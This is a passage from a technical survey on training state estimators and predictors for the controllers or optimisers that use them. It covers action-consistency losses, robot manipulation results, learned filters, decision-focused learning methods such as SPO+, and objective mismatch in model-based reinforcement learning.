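| Variance of action error | 0.37 | 0.12 |

A has the lower squared error, but B's action errors have a third of the variance of A's. If K is the optimal gain for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, B also has the lower task cost. This follows from the identity of Maynard-Zhang and colleagues, in which the excess cost is the squared action error weighted by N, because N is a positive number when there is a single actuator.

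The variance also depends on the correlation between the errors. It would fall to 0.25 if A's two errors always had opposite signs, because they would partly cancel, and rise to 0.49 if they always had the same sign. Simply weighting the squared errors by 9 and 0.25 leaves out this effect, which JᵀJ includes in its off-diagonal entries.

The same cancellation is also a weakness, because an estimate that is 0.1 too high in position and 0.6 too low in speed produces exactly the right action and so has zero action-consistency loss. Error directions that the loss misses exist whenever the controller has fewer outputs than the network has quantities to estimate. In one of the robot tasks below, the network estimates 12 quantities and the controller has 7 outputs, so at any given state, errors in at least five independent directions carry no first-order penalty.

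### Results on five manipulation tasks

Shcherba and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the loss, using five simulated tasks. A robot arm brings a ball to a goal position in one task and pushes a cube across a table in another. In two more, the arm tilts a tray to roll two balls to their goals, through a spiral maze in one and on an open plate in the other. In the fifth, a robot hand with 16 joints turns a cube to a new orientation.

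For each task, they trained a controller by reinforcement learning on the true state, froze it and recorded 10,000 of its episodes. The estimator received the last four frames from two or three cameras, the measured joint positions and the goal. It had to output the positions and velocities of the objects and their offsets from the goal. The state loss L_s was the standardised squared error described in the first section. The main mixed loss was a linear ramp,

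L(p) = (1 − p) L_s + p L_a

where p rises from 0 to 1 during training. A cosine ramp makes the same change with a gentler start and finish. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 closed-loop episodes in which the objects reached their goal, within a tolerance of 1 to 5 cm.

| Training loss | Ball | Cube on table | Tray with maze | Open tray | Cube in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (controller has the true state) | 96.2 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
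| State loss only | 85.2 | 99.0 | 90.0 | 28.9 | 79.2 |
| Linear ramp | 94.8 | 99.2 | 92.7 | 64.1 | 77.2 |
| Cosine ramp | 94.5 | 99.2 | 94.3 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| State loss + 0.1 × action loss | 92.9 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| State loss + action loss | 93.6 | 98.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| State loss, then action loss from halfway | 94.6 | 99.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 79.1 |
| Action loss only | 34.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

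The results for the state loss, the two ramps and the action loss alone are averages over three training runs. Each of the other results comes from a single run. The standard deviation across repeated runs was less than two points, except with the action loss alone.

The linear ramp helped most where the state loss left the most room for improvement. On the open tray, it raised success from 28.9 to 64.1 percent, closing 63 percent of the gap to the controller with the true state. For the ball, it raised success from 85.2 to 94.8 percent, closing 87 percent of the gap. There was no room for improvement with the cube on the table. For the cube in the hand, both ramps did one to two points worse than the state loss. These results support running the controller on the true state first, as the checklist above recommends.

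Part of the advantage may come from faster learning. Every estimator trained for 40,000 steps, and Shcherba and colleagues do not report a longer run with the state loss. Longer training clearly helped another kind of network in the same study, which imitated the controller's actions from the true state. Its success rate on the maze tray rose from 23.6 to 83.2 percent when it trained three times as long.

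Keeping the controller mattered more than the choice of loss. Networks that learned to map images directly to actions averaged at most 49.6 percent on the ball task and less than 1 percent on the cube-in-hand task. An estimator only has to recover the state, because the frozen controller can already do the task once it has the state.

### Why the action loss usually fails alone

The ball task suggests that the action loss collapsed when used alone because training usually failed to find the loss's good minimum, rather than because of blind directions. One of the three runs on that task reached 94.6 percent, as good as the ramps, and the other two ended at 1.9 and 5.9 percent. The successful run located the ball relative to its goal with a median error of 0.83 cm, compared with 1.37 cm for the state loss, while the failed runs were off by metres.

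The likely reason is that the network's first estimates are nearly random, so the controller receives states unlike any it was trained on. At those states, its derivatives provide little information about the direction of the true state. In the extreme case, the controller already outputs its maximum torque, so J is zero and training stops. The state loss moves the estimate towards the true state from any starting point. McAllister and colleagues' pedestrian predictor may have failed for a similar reason when they trained it on the control discrepancy alone.

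The ramps avoid the problem because the action loss dominates only once the estimates are roughly right. A small fixed weight also works, since the state loss then dominates throughout. With a weight of 0.1, results were within 1.9 points of the linear ramp on every task. Equal weights from the start failed on both trays and in the hand. The abrupt switch failed on both trays, even though half the training had used the state loss alone. Shcherba and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but a sudden change in the size of the gradient could have undone the earlier learning.

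A weight of 0.1 has no general meaning, because the two losses have different units. The relative size of their gradients is a better guide to choosing the weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, compared the gradients while training a driving planner together with a learned controller. In the layers shared by the planner and controller, the gradient of the control loss was negligible at first but later became much larger than that of the planning loss. They scaled the control gradient down to a tenth before it reached the planner. The driving score was 69.3 with this scaling, 60.7 with the full gradient and 65.5 with no control gradient. The difference between 69.3 and 65.5 is too small to show clearly that the scaled gradient is better than none.

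The action loss alone has worked in some settings. *Best of Sim and Real* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot controller in simulation, then trains a small network to connect real camera images to it. The loss compares the controller's output with the expert's action in a recorded demonstration, so it doesn't require measuring the true state.

With only ten demonstrations per task, the robot stacked a cube in 73.3 percent of trials, opened a drawer in 43.3 percent and closed a door in 88.3 percent. In a separate stacking test, it succeeded in 75 percent of trials within the training area, compared with 5 percent for a network that regressed the state directly. Huang and colleagues froze a pretrained vision network and trained few parameters, which probably made the search easier. Pretraining alone cannot explain the results, because Shcherba and colleagues also started from a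 pretrained vision network.

### The test on a real robot

Shcherba and colleagues also ran the cube-pushing task on a real arm, using an estimator trained in simulation with the linear ramp. The arm reached the goal in 19 of 25 episodes (76 percent), compared with 99.2 percent in simulation. It ran out of time in four episodes and pushed the cube out of the workspace in two. The main difficulty was that the real cube moved differently from the simulated one under the same actions, which a better estimator would not fix.

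The real-arm tests did not include an estimator trained on the state loss alone, so the 19 successes do not show that the mixed loss helped. In simulation, this was the task on which the two losses performed equally well.

A success rate also does not measure safety. On the trays, a dropped ball and a slow run each count as one failure, and a successful run may have involved dangerous forces. On the real arm, a joint-limit safety check stopped two further attempts, which the researchers restarted and left out of the 25. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 70 percent. The experiments therefore support a task-aware loss but do not show that it reduces harm.

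### What matching actions misses

The action-consistency loss measures the error in the current action but not that error's later effect on the control objective. In the linear-quadratic case, the exact weight on an estimation error is KᵀNK, whereas the loss uses KᵀK. Without N, the loss gives an error in a weak actuator's command the same weight as an equal error in a powerful actuator's command.

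A path-following rule for cars, the Stanley controller, shows how much this can matter even with one actuator. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, use it in this form, where v is the speed:

steering angle = 1.3 × heading error + arctan(1.8 × distance from path / v)

If the network misjudges the distance from the path by 0.1 m, the steering angle changes by about 0.09 radians at 2 m/s and 0.03 radians at 6 m/s. The action loss squares this change, so it would give the error nine times as much weight at the lower speed. But a faster car moves sideways more quickly for the same steering angle, so once the heading term has balanced the error, the car drifts off the path at about 0.14 m/s in both cases.

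One remedy is to extend the loss calculation past the controller's action to the plant's response. Jahncke and Betz first trained a network on ordinary position error to locate a small race car from laser scans. To retrain it with a control loss, they passed its estimate through the Stanley controller, moved a simple model of the car forward by two steps of 0.01 seconds, and penalized the squared distance from the planned path. Retraining reduced the control loss, but a horizon of 0.02 seconds captures little of a steering error's eventual effect. They retrained with learning rates below 10⁻⁷, which may explain why the abrupt change of loss did not cause a collapse.

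Wang and colleagues provide closed-loop evidence for basing the loss on the motion that commands produce, although they trained a controller and not an estimator. They trained one version to copy an expert's commands and another to reproduce the expert's positions, headings and speeds over two seconds, with its commands passing through a differentiable model of the car. The version that copied commands had the lower steering error on recorded data (0.0094 against 0.0145), but it drove worse on 52 difficult simulated routes, with a driving score of 62.0 against 69.3.

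The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The recordings contained only four commands per second, while the car needed 20. The command-copying version also lacked some training examples that required the car model. The car model did not have to be very accurate to help. With a much simpler one, the driving score was 68.6, though the ride was less smooth.

Without a plant model, the designer can still convert errors into units that matter for the task. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) multiplies the estimation error by a Jacobian that maps it to task coordinates, then divides each squared component by the square of its tolerance. If a gripper may miss by 1 cm sideways but 5 cm in depth, a sideways error counts 25 times as much as an equal error in depth. The method uses this score to plan movements, but the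 score could also serve as a training loss.

Plain action matching can still perform well. In *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, a network trained this way had a median excess cost of 0.4 percent on 15 simulated linear systems from its training set. On 13 new systems, the median was 1.0 percent after brief fine-tuning.

Squared action error also ignores direction, so braking too gently is penalized as much as braking too hard. If an image fits two states that call for opposite actions, the loss is smallest when the controller outputs their average. A car that cannot tell whether an obstacle is on its left or right would then drive straight at it. For a similar problem in braking, Wang and colleagues use an asymmetric loss that penalizes being too fast or too far ahead four times as heavily as being too slow or too far behind.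 The best output is then the 20th percentile of the plausible values, so the car stops once the probability that it needs to exceeds 20 percent. Removing the asymmetry lowered the driving score from 69.3 to 65.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Learned filters

A Kalman filter predicts the next state from a model of the plant, then corrects the prediction by the difference between the expected and actual measurements, multiplied by a gain. *LQGNet* (Goldgraber Casspi, Hüsser et al., 2022) used a neural network to compute the gain and trained it on the closed-loop cost, with a fixed linear controller in the loop. When the plant model was correct, the learned filter was close to optimal in both estimation and control. When the true dynamics differed from the model by a 20-degree rotation, it controlled the plant better than a standard Kalman filter with the same controller, even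 though its state estimates were inaccurate.

An estimator trained on the task cost through a frozen controller can learn to compensate for the controller's flaws. In the one-dimensional example from the section on certainty equivalence, the best action is −0.618 times the estimate. If the frozen controller uses −0.5 instead, training on the task cost will push the network to output 1.236 times the conditional mean. The action-consistency loss would not cause this scaling, because its target is the frozen controller's own action on the true state.

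Training on the task loss can also help when nobody can measure the estimated quantity, such as the force of the wind on a drone. *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation for Robust Flight Control* (2022) estimates such forces by fitting a model to a sliding window of recent measurements. A neural network sets the weights of the fit and learns from the drone's deviation from its planned path, so it needs no record of the true forces. The method reduced tracking error by up to 86.3 percent compared with other methods, and force-estimation error by up to 51 percent.

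Torshizi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Neural Moving Horizon Estimation for Robust Quadrotor Control in Varying Conditions*, extended this approach to changing winds and tested it on a small real drone with household fans. The largest position error was 20.3 percent lower than with earlier work, but the main change was a rule for choosing which winds to train in, so the gain is weak evidence about the loss. Their loss also compares the planned path with the estimated state, not the true one. In principle, a filter could lower it by estimating that the drone is on its path when the wind has blown it off, so the test needs an independent measurement of position.

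The label "task-aware" does not always refer to control. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses it for a filter trained on squared state error, a standard loss. Conventional training can also be enough for a working control loop. In *Observer-based neural networks for flow estimation and control*, Déda, Dawson and colleagues (2025) trained estimators for simulated fluid flows without involving the controller, and a previously trained controller could then use the estimates to control the flows.

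An estimator trained for one controller can give misleading estimates to other parts of the system. A collision monitor, for example, needs the car's real position, not the position that produces the best steering. Jahncke and Betz therefore run an unaltered copy of the network alongside the retrained one. The copy estimates the car's actual position, and the difference between the two outputs shows how far retraining has shifted the estimate.

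## Training a predictor through an optimiser: decision-focused learning

Many predictors feed an optimiser instead of a fixed control rule. The optimiser picks the option with the lowest predicted cost, so a prediction error does harm only if it changes the choice.

Operations researchers call this arrangement predict-then-optimise. Let c be the list of true costs and ĉ the list of predicted costs. The optimiser picks z*(ĉ), the allowed decision z with the lowest predicted cost ĉᵀz. The regret of that decision is

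regret(ĉ, c) = cᵀz*(ĉ) − cᵀz*(c)

The first term is the true cost of the decision, and the second is the true cost of the best decision with hindsight. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to minimise the average regret, or a substitute that is easier to minimise.

Suppose a car can either brake, which has a known cost of 4, or continue, which has a true cost of 10 because a pedestrian is about to cross. The network must predict the cost of continuing.

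| Predicted cost of continuing | Squared error | Choice | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | Continue | 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 100 | Brake | 4 | 0 |

The prediction of 3 is closer to the truth but leads to the wrong choice. Regret also depends on how much worse the wrong choice is. If the true cost of continuing were 4.1, a prediction of 3 would still make the car continue, but the regret would be only 0.1. The action-consistency loss would be the same in both cases.

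The idea goes back at least to 1997, when Yoshua Bengio trained a network to predict financial prices and tuned it on the returns of the trading strategy that used its predictions. Two papers from 2017 turned it into a general method. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter showed how to differentiate through an optimiser that plans under uncertainty. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced a substitute loss for optimisers whose objective is linear in the predicted quantities.

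When the cost is linear, the optimiser needs only the mean cost of each option. A network that outputs the conditional mean therefore minimises expected regret, as Elmachtoub and Grigas prove for cases where the mean costs have a single best decision. Decision-focused training helps when the network can't output this mean, as with the misspecified models discussed earlier. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The best choice changes at about x = 1. The best-fitting straight line puts the change at x = 4, while a line that fits the data much worse puts it correctly near x = 1.

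### Why regret has no useful gradient

Let p be the predicted cost of continuing. In the braking example, the regret is 6 for every p below 4 and 0 for every p above 4. At p = 3 the slope of the regret is zero, because a prediction of 3.01 leads to the same choice. Gradient descent changes the network's weights in proportion to this slope, so it leaves them unchanged even though the decision is wrong. At p = 4 the regret jumps, so it has no slope there.

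The same happens whenever the optimiser picks from a finite list or solves a linear program, a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. The best decision of a linear program lies at a corner of the allowed region and stays there until the predicted costs change enough to make another corner better. Three common remedies are a substitute loss with a useful slope, a smooth optimiser, and a smoothed or learned approximation of the regret.

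### The SPO+ loss

The substitute loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, called SPO+, is

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over z of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀz + 2ĉᵀz*(c) − cᵀz*(c)

where z ranges over the allowed decisions. It is never smaller than the regret, and it is convex in ĉ, so it has no false minima in the space of predictions.

In the braking example c = (4, 10) and ĉ = (4, p). The maximum is the larger of −4, for braking, and 10 − 2p, for continuing. The other two terms are 8 and −4. The sum simplifies to

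SPO+ = max(0, 14 − 2p)

The SPO+ loss is 8 at a prediction of p = 3 and 0 at p = 20. Below p = 7 the slope is −2, so training raises the prediction. At p = 5 the choice is already right, but the loss is still 4. It reaches zero only at p = 7, halfway between the cost of braking and the true cost of continuing, so SPO+ adds a safety margin around the point where the decision changes.

For training, the network needs only a subgradient, which plays the role of the slope at corners of the loss:

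2( z*(c) − z*(2ĉ − c) )

The designer can compute z*(c) once per example and store it. Each training step then calls the optimiser once, with the costs 2ĉ − c, and does not need its derivative. At p = 3 these costs are 4 for braking and −4 for continuing, so the optimiser selects continuing. The subgradient is 2 for braking and −2 for continuing, and a step against it raises the predicted cost of continuing.

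Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated road grids with 40 segments, using a linear model to predict travel costs from five features. When the true costs were close to linear in the features, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead on noisy data. When the true costs followed a polynomial of degree six or eight, SPO+ clearly beat least squares. It also beat random forests, a far more flexible method, with 1,000 examples, but random forests matched it with 5,000.

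The guarantee that SPO+ leads to the same decisions as regret, given unlimited data and capacity, requires the costs to be distributed symmetrically around their mean. Costs that include rare accidents are not. Suppose that, for a given image, continuing costs 0 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.05. The mean is 10, so the car should brake, and a network trained on squared error would output 10. The average SPO+ loss is

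0.95 × max(0, 2p − 4) + 0.05 × max(0, 204 − 2p)

This is smallest at p = 2, so the car continues, at an average cost of 10 instead of 4. This happens because the loss has the same slope for a harmless outcome as for a disaster, and harmless outcomes are far more common. A designer with a simulator can avoid this by replaying each situation many times and training on the average cost. The target is then 10 in every example, and SPO+ again pushes the prediction to 7 or more.

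### Differentiating a smooth optimiser

If the decision changes gradually with the prediction, the designer can compute the slope of the true cost directly. Let the optimiser choose z to minimise a smooth function F(z, p) that curves upwards in z. Without constraints, the derivative with respect to z is zero at the best decision:

F_z(z*(p), p) = 0

This equation holds for every p, so its total derivative with respect to p is also zero:

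F_zz · dz*/dp + F_zp = 0, and therefore dz*/dp = −F_zz⁻¹ F_zp

Here F_zz is the matrix of second derivatives in z, and F_zp contains the mixed second derivatives. Multiplying dz*/dp by the derivative of the true cost with respect to z gives the gradient for training. This method, called implicit differentiation, uses only the solution, so it works whatever algorithm the optimiser used.

To apply it to the braking example, let z be the strength of braking, from 0 (continue) to 1 (full braking), and add a smoothing term:

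F(z, p) = 4z + p(1 − z) + 10(z − ½)²

Then z* = ½ + (p − 4)/20 and dz*/dp = 0.05. At p = 3 the car brakes at 45 percent. The true cost, 4z + 10(1 − z), falls by 6 per unit of braking, so its slope with respect to the prediction is −6 × 0.05 = −0.3, and training now raises the prediction.

However, the smoothing changes the problem. With a factor of 10, the slope is nonzero for predictions between −6 and 14. Reducing the factor to 0.5 brings the smooth optimiser much closer to the real choice between braking and continuing, but the slope is then nonzero only between 3.5 and 4.5, so training again cannot correct a network that predicts 3.

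When the decision has constraints, the designer differentiates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that characterise the best decision z*. This gives a system of linear equations for dz*/dp. Xu and Teng (2026) prove in *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* that, for quadratic programs, the designer can leave out the inequality constraints whose limits z* does not reach, which makes the system much smaller.

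Donti and colleagues tested the method on data from a real electricity grid, training on seven years and testing on the next 1.75 years, with ten runs per method. A network predicted demand for each of the next 24 hours from recent demand, temperatures and the calendar. The optimiser then scheduled generation, with a penalty of 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess, a small quadratic penalty, and a limit on how much generation could change from one hour to the next. It assumed normally distributed errors, an assumption the researchers knew to be wrong.

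The network trained on the task cost had a 38.6 percent lower cost than one trained on squared error, although its predictions were less accurate. Its cost was only 8.6 percent lower than that of a network trained on squared errors periodically reweighted by cost. These figures imply that reweighting alone cut the cost by about 33 percent, so most of the gain did not require differentiating the optimiser, though the reweighted network's results varied widely between runs. In a second test, on charging a battery as prices changed, the average improvements were not statistically significant.

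Computing time has limited the method, because every training example needs its own optimisation. For a standard test grid with 118 nodes and a 24-hour schedule, one pass through the training data took 38.65 minutes with the usual software. Xu and Teng cut this to 9.55 minutes, with similar grid operating costs, partly by starting each optimisation from an earlier solution. Their tests are open-loop in the sense used here, because the schedule has no effect on later demand or weather. They call the training "closed-loop" because the loss includes the cost of correcting the schedule once the true demand is known.

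They also tested a loss that takes less computation, the squared difference between the planned cost under the forecast and the best cost under the true values. A pass took only 1.68 minutes because the gradient doesn't require the derivative of the decision. However, this loss can be small even when the forecast leads to a harmful decision. In the original braking problem, a prediction of 3.9 gives a planned cost of 3.9 and the best true cost is 4, so the loss is only 0.01 while the regret is 6.

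### Perturbed and learned surrogates

Perturbation methods add random noise to the prediction, run the optimiser on many noisy copies and average the results. With normal noise of standard deviation 2, a prediction of 3 leads the car to continue 69 percent of the time, for an average regret of 4.1. Raising the prediction makes the car brake more often, so the average regret falls, with a slope of about −1.1 at p = 3. The slope shrinks far from the decision boundary and is almost zero at p = −4.

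A learned surrogate is a function fitted to regret values computed by running the optimiser. The predictor then trains with this function as its loss, since it takes little compute to evaluate and differentiate. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) describes a surrogate that is itself fitted while the predictor trains and replaces most calls to the optimiser, which matters when planning problems take a long time to solve.

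Another approach takes the gradient of the squared error and removes the part that cannot affect the decision, as in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026). For example, if a network overestimates the costs of braking and continuing by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same, so the error needs no correction.

Training on regret alone can leave predictions that are useless for anything but the decision, because multiplying both predicted costs by a thousand leaves the choice unchanged. Such training can also be unstable. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) use the gradient of the prediction loss to guide training at first and then reduce its influence, much as Shcherba and colleagues ramped from a state loss to an action loss. The 2025 paper reports lower regret and steadier training.

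### Learning the prediction loss from the task

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TaskMet*, keep a squared error as the training loss but learn its weights from the task. The prediction loss is

L(θ, φ) = average of (ŷ − y)ᵀ Λ_φ(x) (ŷ − y)

where ŷ is the prediction, y the true value, and θ the predictor's parameters. A second network with parameters φ outputs the weight matrix Λ, also called the metric, from the input x. Training alternates between two steps:

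1. Hold the metric fixed and train the predictor for a number of steps on L.
2. Compute the task cost of the resulting decisions, and change φ to lower it.

The second step requires knowing how φ affects the trained predictor. We find this by implicit differentiation again, now applied to the condition that the gradient of L with respect to θ is zero at the end of training.

Bansal and colleagues compared four losses on three tasks. In the first task, the optimiser picks the most valuable of 50 items. Each item's true value is 10x³ − 6.5x, with x between −1 and 1, but the predictor can only fit a straight line. The other tasks are choosing two websites for advertisements and dividing money among stocks. The locally optimised loss in the table is a learned surrogate that fits a quadratic to the task cost around each training example. Decision quality is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect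 ones.

| Training loss | Quality, items | Quality, websites | Quality, stocks | Squared error, websites (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.96 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| Task cost only | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 71.7 |
| Locally optimised loss | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 35.9 |
| TaskMet | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 9.7 |

The first task shows that standard training can fail badly. The least-squares line slopes slightly downwards, so the optimiser picks the item with the lowest x, which is close to the worst. TaskMet gives more weight to the most valuable items, which have x near 1, and the line then slopes upwards. Training on the task cost alone did well in some runs and got stuck in others. On the stocks, where good decisions depend on accurate predictions throughout, squared error did as well as TaskMet.

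TaskMet's weights depend only on the input, so the conditional mean remains the best prediction, as with the weight matrices discussed earlier. The predictions therefore keep their meaning, but unlike the pinball loss, TaskMet does not make a sufficiently flexible network's predictions cautious. Bansal and colleagues also warn that bad gradients can collapse the metric and that the predictor may not recover.

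### When the prediction enters a constraint

So far, wrong predictions have led to suboptimal decisions. When a prediction sets a constraint, an error can make the optimiser's plan impossible or unsafe. Suppose an optimiser maximises a car's speed v, provided the car can still stop before an obstacle at distance d. With braking at 5 m/s², the constraint is v²/10 ≤ d. At a true distance of 20 m, the highest safe speed is 14.1 m/s. If the network predicts 30 m, the optimiser chooses 17.3 m/s, and the car needs 30 m to stop.

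Plain regret is misleading here. If the objective is to minimise travel time, the unsafe plan has negative regret because it is faster than the best safe plan, so training would reward the overestimate.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, replace regret with two losses. Write each constraint as g(z, ρ) ≤ 0, where ρ stands for the quantities the network predicts. Whenever the optimiser's plan z⁻ violates some constraints under the true values, the infeasibility loss adds up, over those constraints,

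softplus( m − g(z⁻, ρ̂) ), with softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ)

The loss is small only if the predicted constraints rule out the plan by at least the margin m. For the car, this loss pushes the predicted distance down from 30 m. The other loss penalises predictions that rule out the truly best plan, so it pushes the predicted distance up when that distance is below 20 m. A single number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two losses.

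In this one-dimensional example, the balance between the two losses works much like the fraction τ in the pinball loss. If the margin is negligible and straight lines replace the softplus curves, weighting infeasibility at 0.9 and the other loss at 0.1 makes the 10th percentile of the distance the best prediction. The method extends this deliberate caution to problems with many constraints, where the designer could not easily choose which percentile of which quantity to use. Across several optimisation problems, Mandi and colleagues found that one setting of the weight matched or beat existing methods on both feasibility and cost. But the weight only makes violations rarer in training and does not guarantee a safe plan.

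Some systems can correct a bad plan once the true values are known. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) measures regret after such a correction, so regret is never negative. If the car at 17.3 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, it stops in 18.7 m, and the regret is the cost of the emergency stop. If it can't brake that hard, no correction exists, and the designer needs an explicit penalty for the collision.

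### Regret is not harm

Regret subtracts the cost of the best possible decision under perfect information, so an unavoidable crash has zero regret. This is reasonable for training on average outcomes, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the network. The subtraction does matter when the designer focuses on the worst cases.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, train on the CVaR of regret by giving more weight to the SPO+ subgradients of examples with high losses. They illustrate the difference between regret and cost with two routes. The steady route always takes 30 minutes, while the tunnel route takes 5 minutes on the one day in ten when the tunnel is open and 40 minutes otherwise. The worst 10 percent of travel times average 30 minutes on the steady route and 40 on the tunnel route, so the steady route has the lower CVaR of travel time.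 The worst 10 percent of regrets average 25 minutes on the steady route, because it misses the open tunnel, and 10 on the tunnel route. Minimising the CVaR of regret therefore selects the tunnel route, even though it is slower nine days out of ten. For a safety-aware loss, the tail of the cost is usually a better target than the tail of regret.

### From one decision to a sequence

In all these examples, the optimiser makes one decision, which determines the cost. In a control loop it makes many decisions, which changes the problem in three ways.

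In a control loop, actions alter the later data. We can calculate what a different generation schedule would have cost, because demand would have been the same. But if a car brakes for a pedestrian, the recording does not show what would have happened if it had continued. The true cost of continuing is therefore missing, and regret cannot be calculated without a simulator or an estimate. The inputs also drift with the car's behaviour, as in any closed loop, and decision-focused predictors can perform much worse when the data shift. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) trains against worst-case data from a generative model to counter this, but in its application, computing capacity for language models, the shifts come from users and not from the system's own decisions.

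Regret computed over a single step can also favour the wrong action, because some costs arrive later. Suppose braking now costs 4, while continuing costs nothing now but forces an emergency stop a second later at a cost of 15. Over the first step alone, regret is 4 for braking and 0 for continuing. Over both steps, it is 0 for braking and 11 for continuing.

The obvious remedy is to include all later costs in each option's cost, as the 10 for continuing did in the braking example, but those costs depend on what the car does later. Continuing now may cost only 3 if the network will recognise the pedestrian in the next frame and the car can still stop gently, but 10 if the network will miss the pedestrian again. Whether continuing is a mistake therefore depends on the network's later predictions, which change during training.

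The natural measure for a sequence is the regret of a whole policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state:

regret = J(π*) − J(π_θ), with J(π) = E[ Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, β is a discount factor below 1, π* is the best policy, and π_θ is the policy that the optimiser computes from the network's predictions. J is now a reward, so higher is better.

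In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) apply this idea to simulators used to choose among policies, such as treatment plans. They prove that when a model can't match the real system exactly, minimising its one-step prediction error can rank policies in the wrong order for some rewards. Their loss adds a penalty for wrong rankings. To compute it, they simulate each policy for a limited number of steps and add an estimate of the later reward, learned from recorded data. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this cut the regret of the chosen policy by more than half, while squared prediction error rose by 17 percent. The model is trained on estimated rankings, so errors in those rankings carry over to it.

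Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, train through an optimiser that computes the whole policy. An MDP is a Markov decision process, as in the risk calculation of Corso and colleagues. The network predicts the rewards and the transition probabilities, and the optimiser finds the best policy for the predicted process. It does so with a linear program over y(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the system takes action a in state s:

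maximise r_θᵀy subject to H_θ y = γ and y ≥ 0

The vector γ holds the probabilities of the starting states. Under the constraint H_θ y = γ, the system can enter a state only by starting there or by arriving from another state, with the predicted probabilities. The prediction thus appears in both the objective and the constraints.

The true regret is still flat almost everywhere, because the policy changes only when another action becomes best in some state. Multiplying the true rewards by the predicted visits y instead gives a loss with a gradient, but it favours predictions that are too optimistic. Suppose a system starts in a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is β = 0.9. At each step it has a 50 percent chance of falling permanently into a bad state with a reward of 0. The true discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. A network that predicts no falls would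 predict 10 discounted visits to the good state and score 10.

Zhao and colleagues correct this with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds two terms for violations of the true constraints:

L = −r_trueᵀy + (H_true y − γ)ᵀν + κ‖H_true y − γ‖²

Here ν holds the true value of starting in each state, which the solver computes anyway, and κ is a positive weight. In the example, the optimistic prediction implies 4.5 more visits to the good state than the true probabilities allow. The value of that state is 1.82, so the middle term adds 8.18 and cancels the false gain exactly, since −10 + 8.18 = −1.82. The last term then gives the optimistic prediction a higher loss than the true one. The true parameters provably always minimise this loss. The method smooths the remaining jumps by solving several randomly simplified versions of the linear program and averaging the solutions, but the proof does not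 automatically cover this step.

The comparison used three simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, standard training followed by optimisation had a mean regret of about 45, and an earlier method that differentiates the KKT conditions had about 10. The new method had about 24 in its basic form, 9 with averaging, and 3 when it also learned a compact description of the states. That last version trained 7.5 times as fast as the earlier method. The gains were modest in an inventory task, where standard training already did well.

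The remaining task is the closest to a safety problem. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −50 for a fall. Ice makes some cells near the edge slippery, and the network must infer the location of the ice from noisy weather data. The best decision-focused versions had lower regret than standard training, including when the test contained mostly one kind of ice. But regret combines falls with detours, so lower regret does not necessarily mean that the agent fell less often.

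In the grid and inventory tasks, the network predicts the process once, before the first action, and training requires the true rewards and transition probabilities of every example. A pedestrian predictor in a car must predict again at every frame, and nobody can supply the true probabilities. In the CartPole experiment, the network learned from recorded transitions instead of true probabilities, but a separate policy had produced those recordings, so the network did not train on the states its own decisions led to.

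## Training a dynamics model for the controller that will use it

The network can also model the plant, so that MPC can compare possible actions before applying one. Designers usually fit this dynamics model to recorded data by minimising its prediction error. The controller then searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. This search can increase the effect of prediction errors, because it favours actions whose cost the model underestimates.

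### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Objective mismatch arises when a model is trained to maximise the likelihood of its predictions, but the controller that uses it has to maximise reward. The researchers trained networks to predict the next state of a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a planner chose the actions with the highest predicted reward. Across 1,000 of these models and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, those with a higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to achieve a higher reward. Likelihood on data spread over the whole state space had no clear relation to reward.

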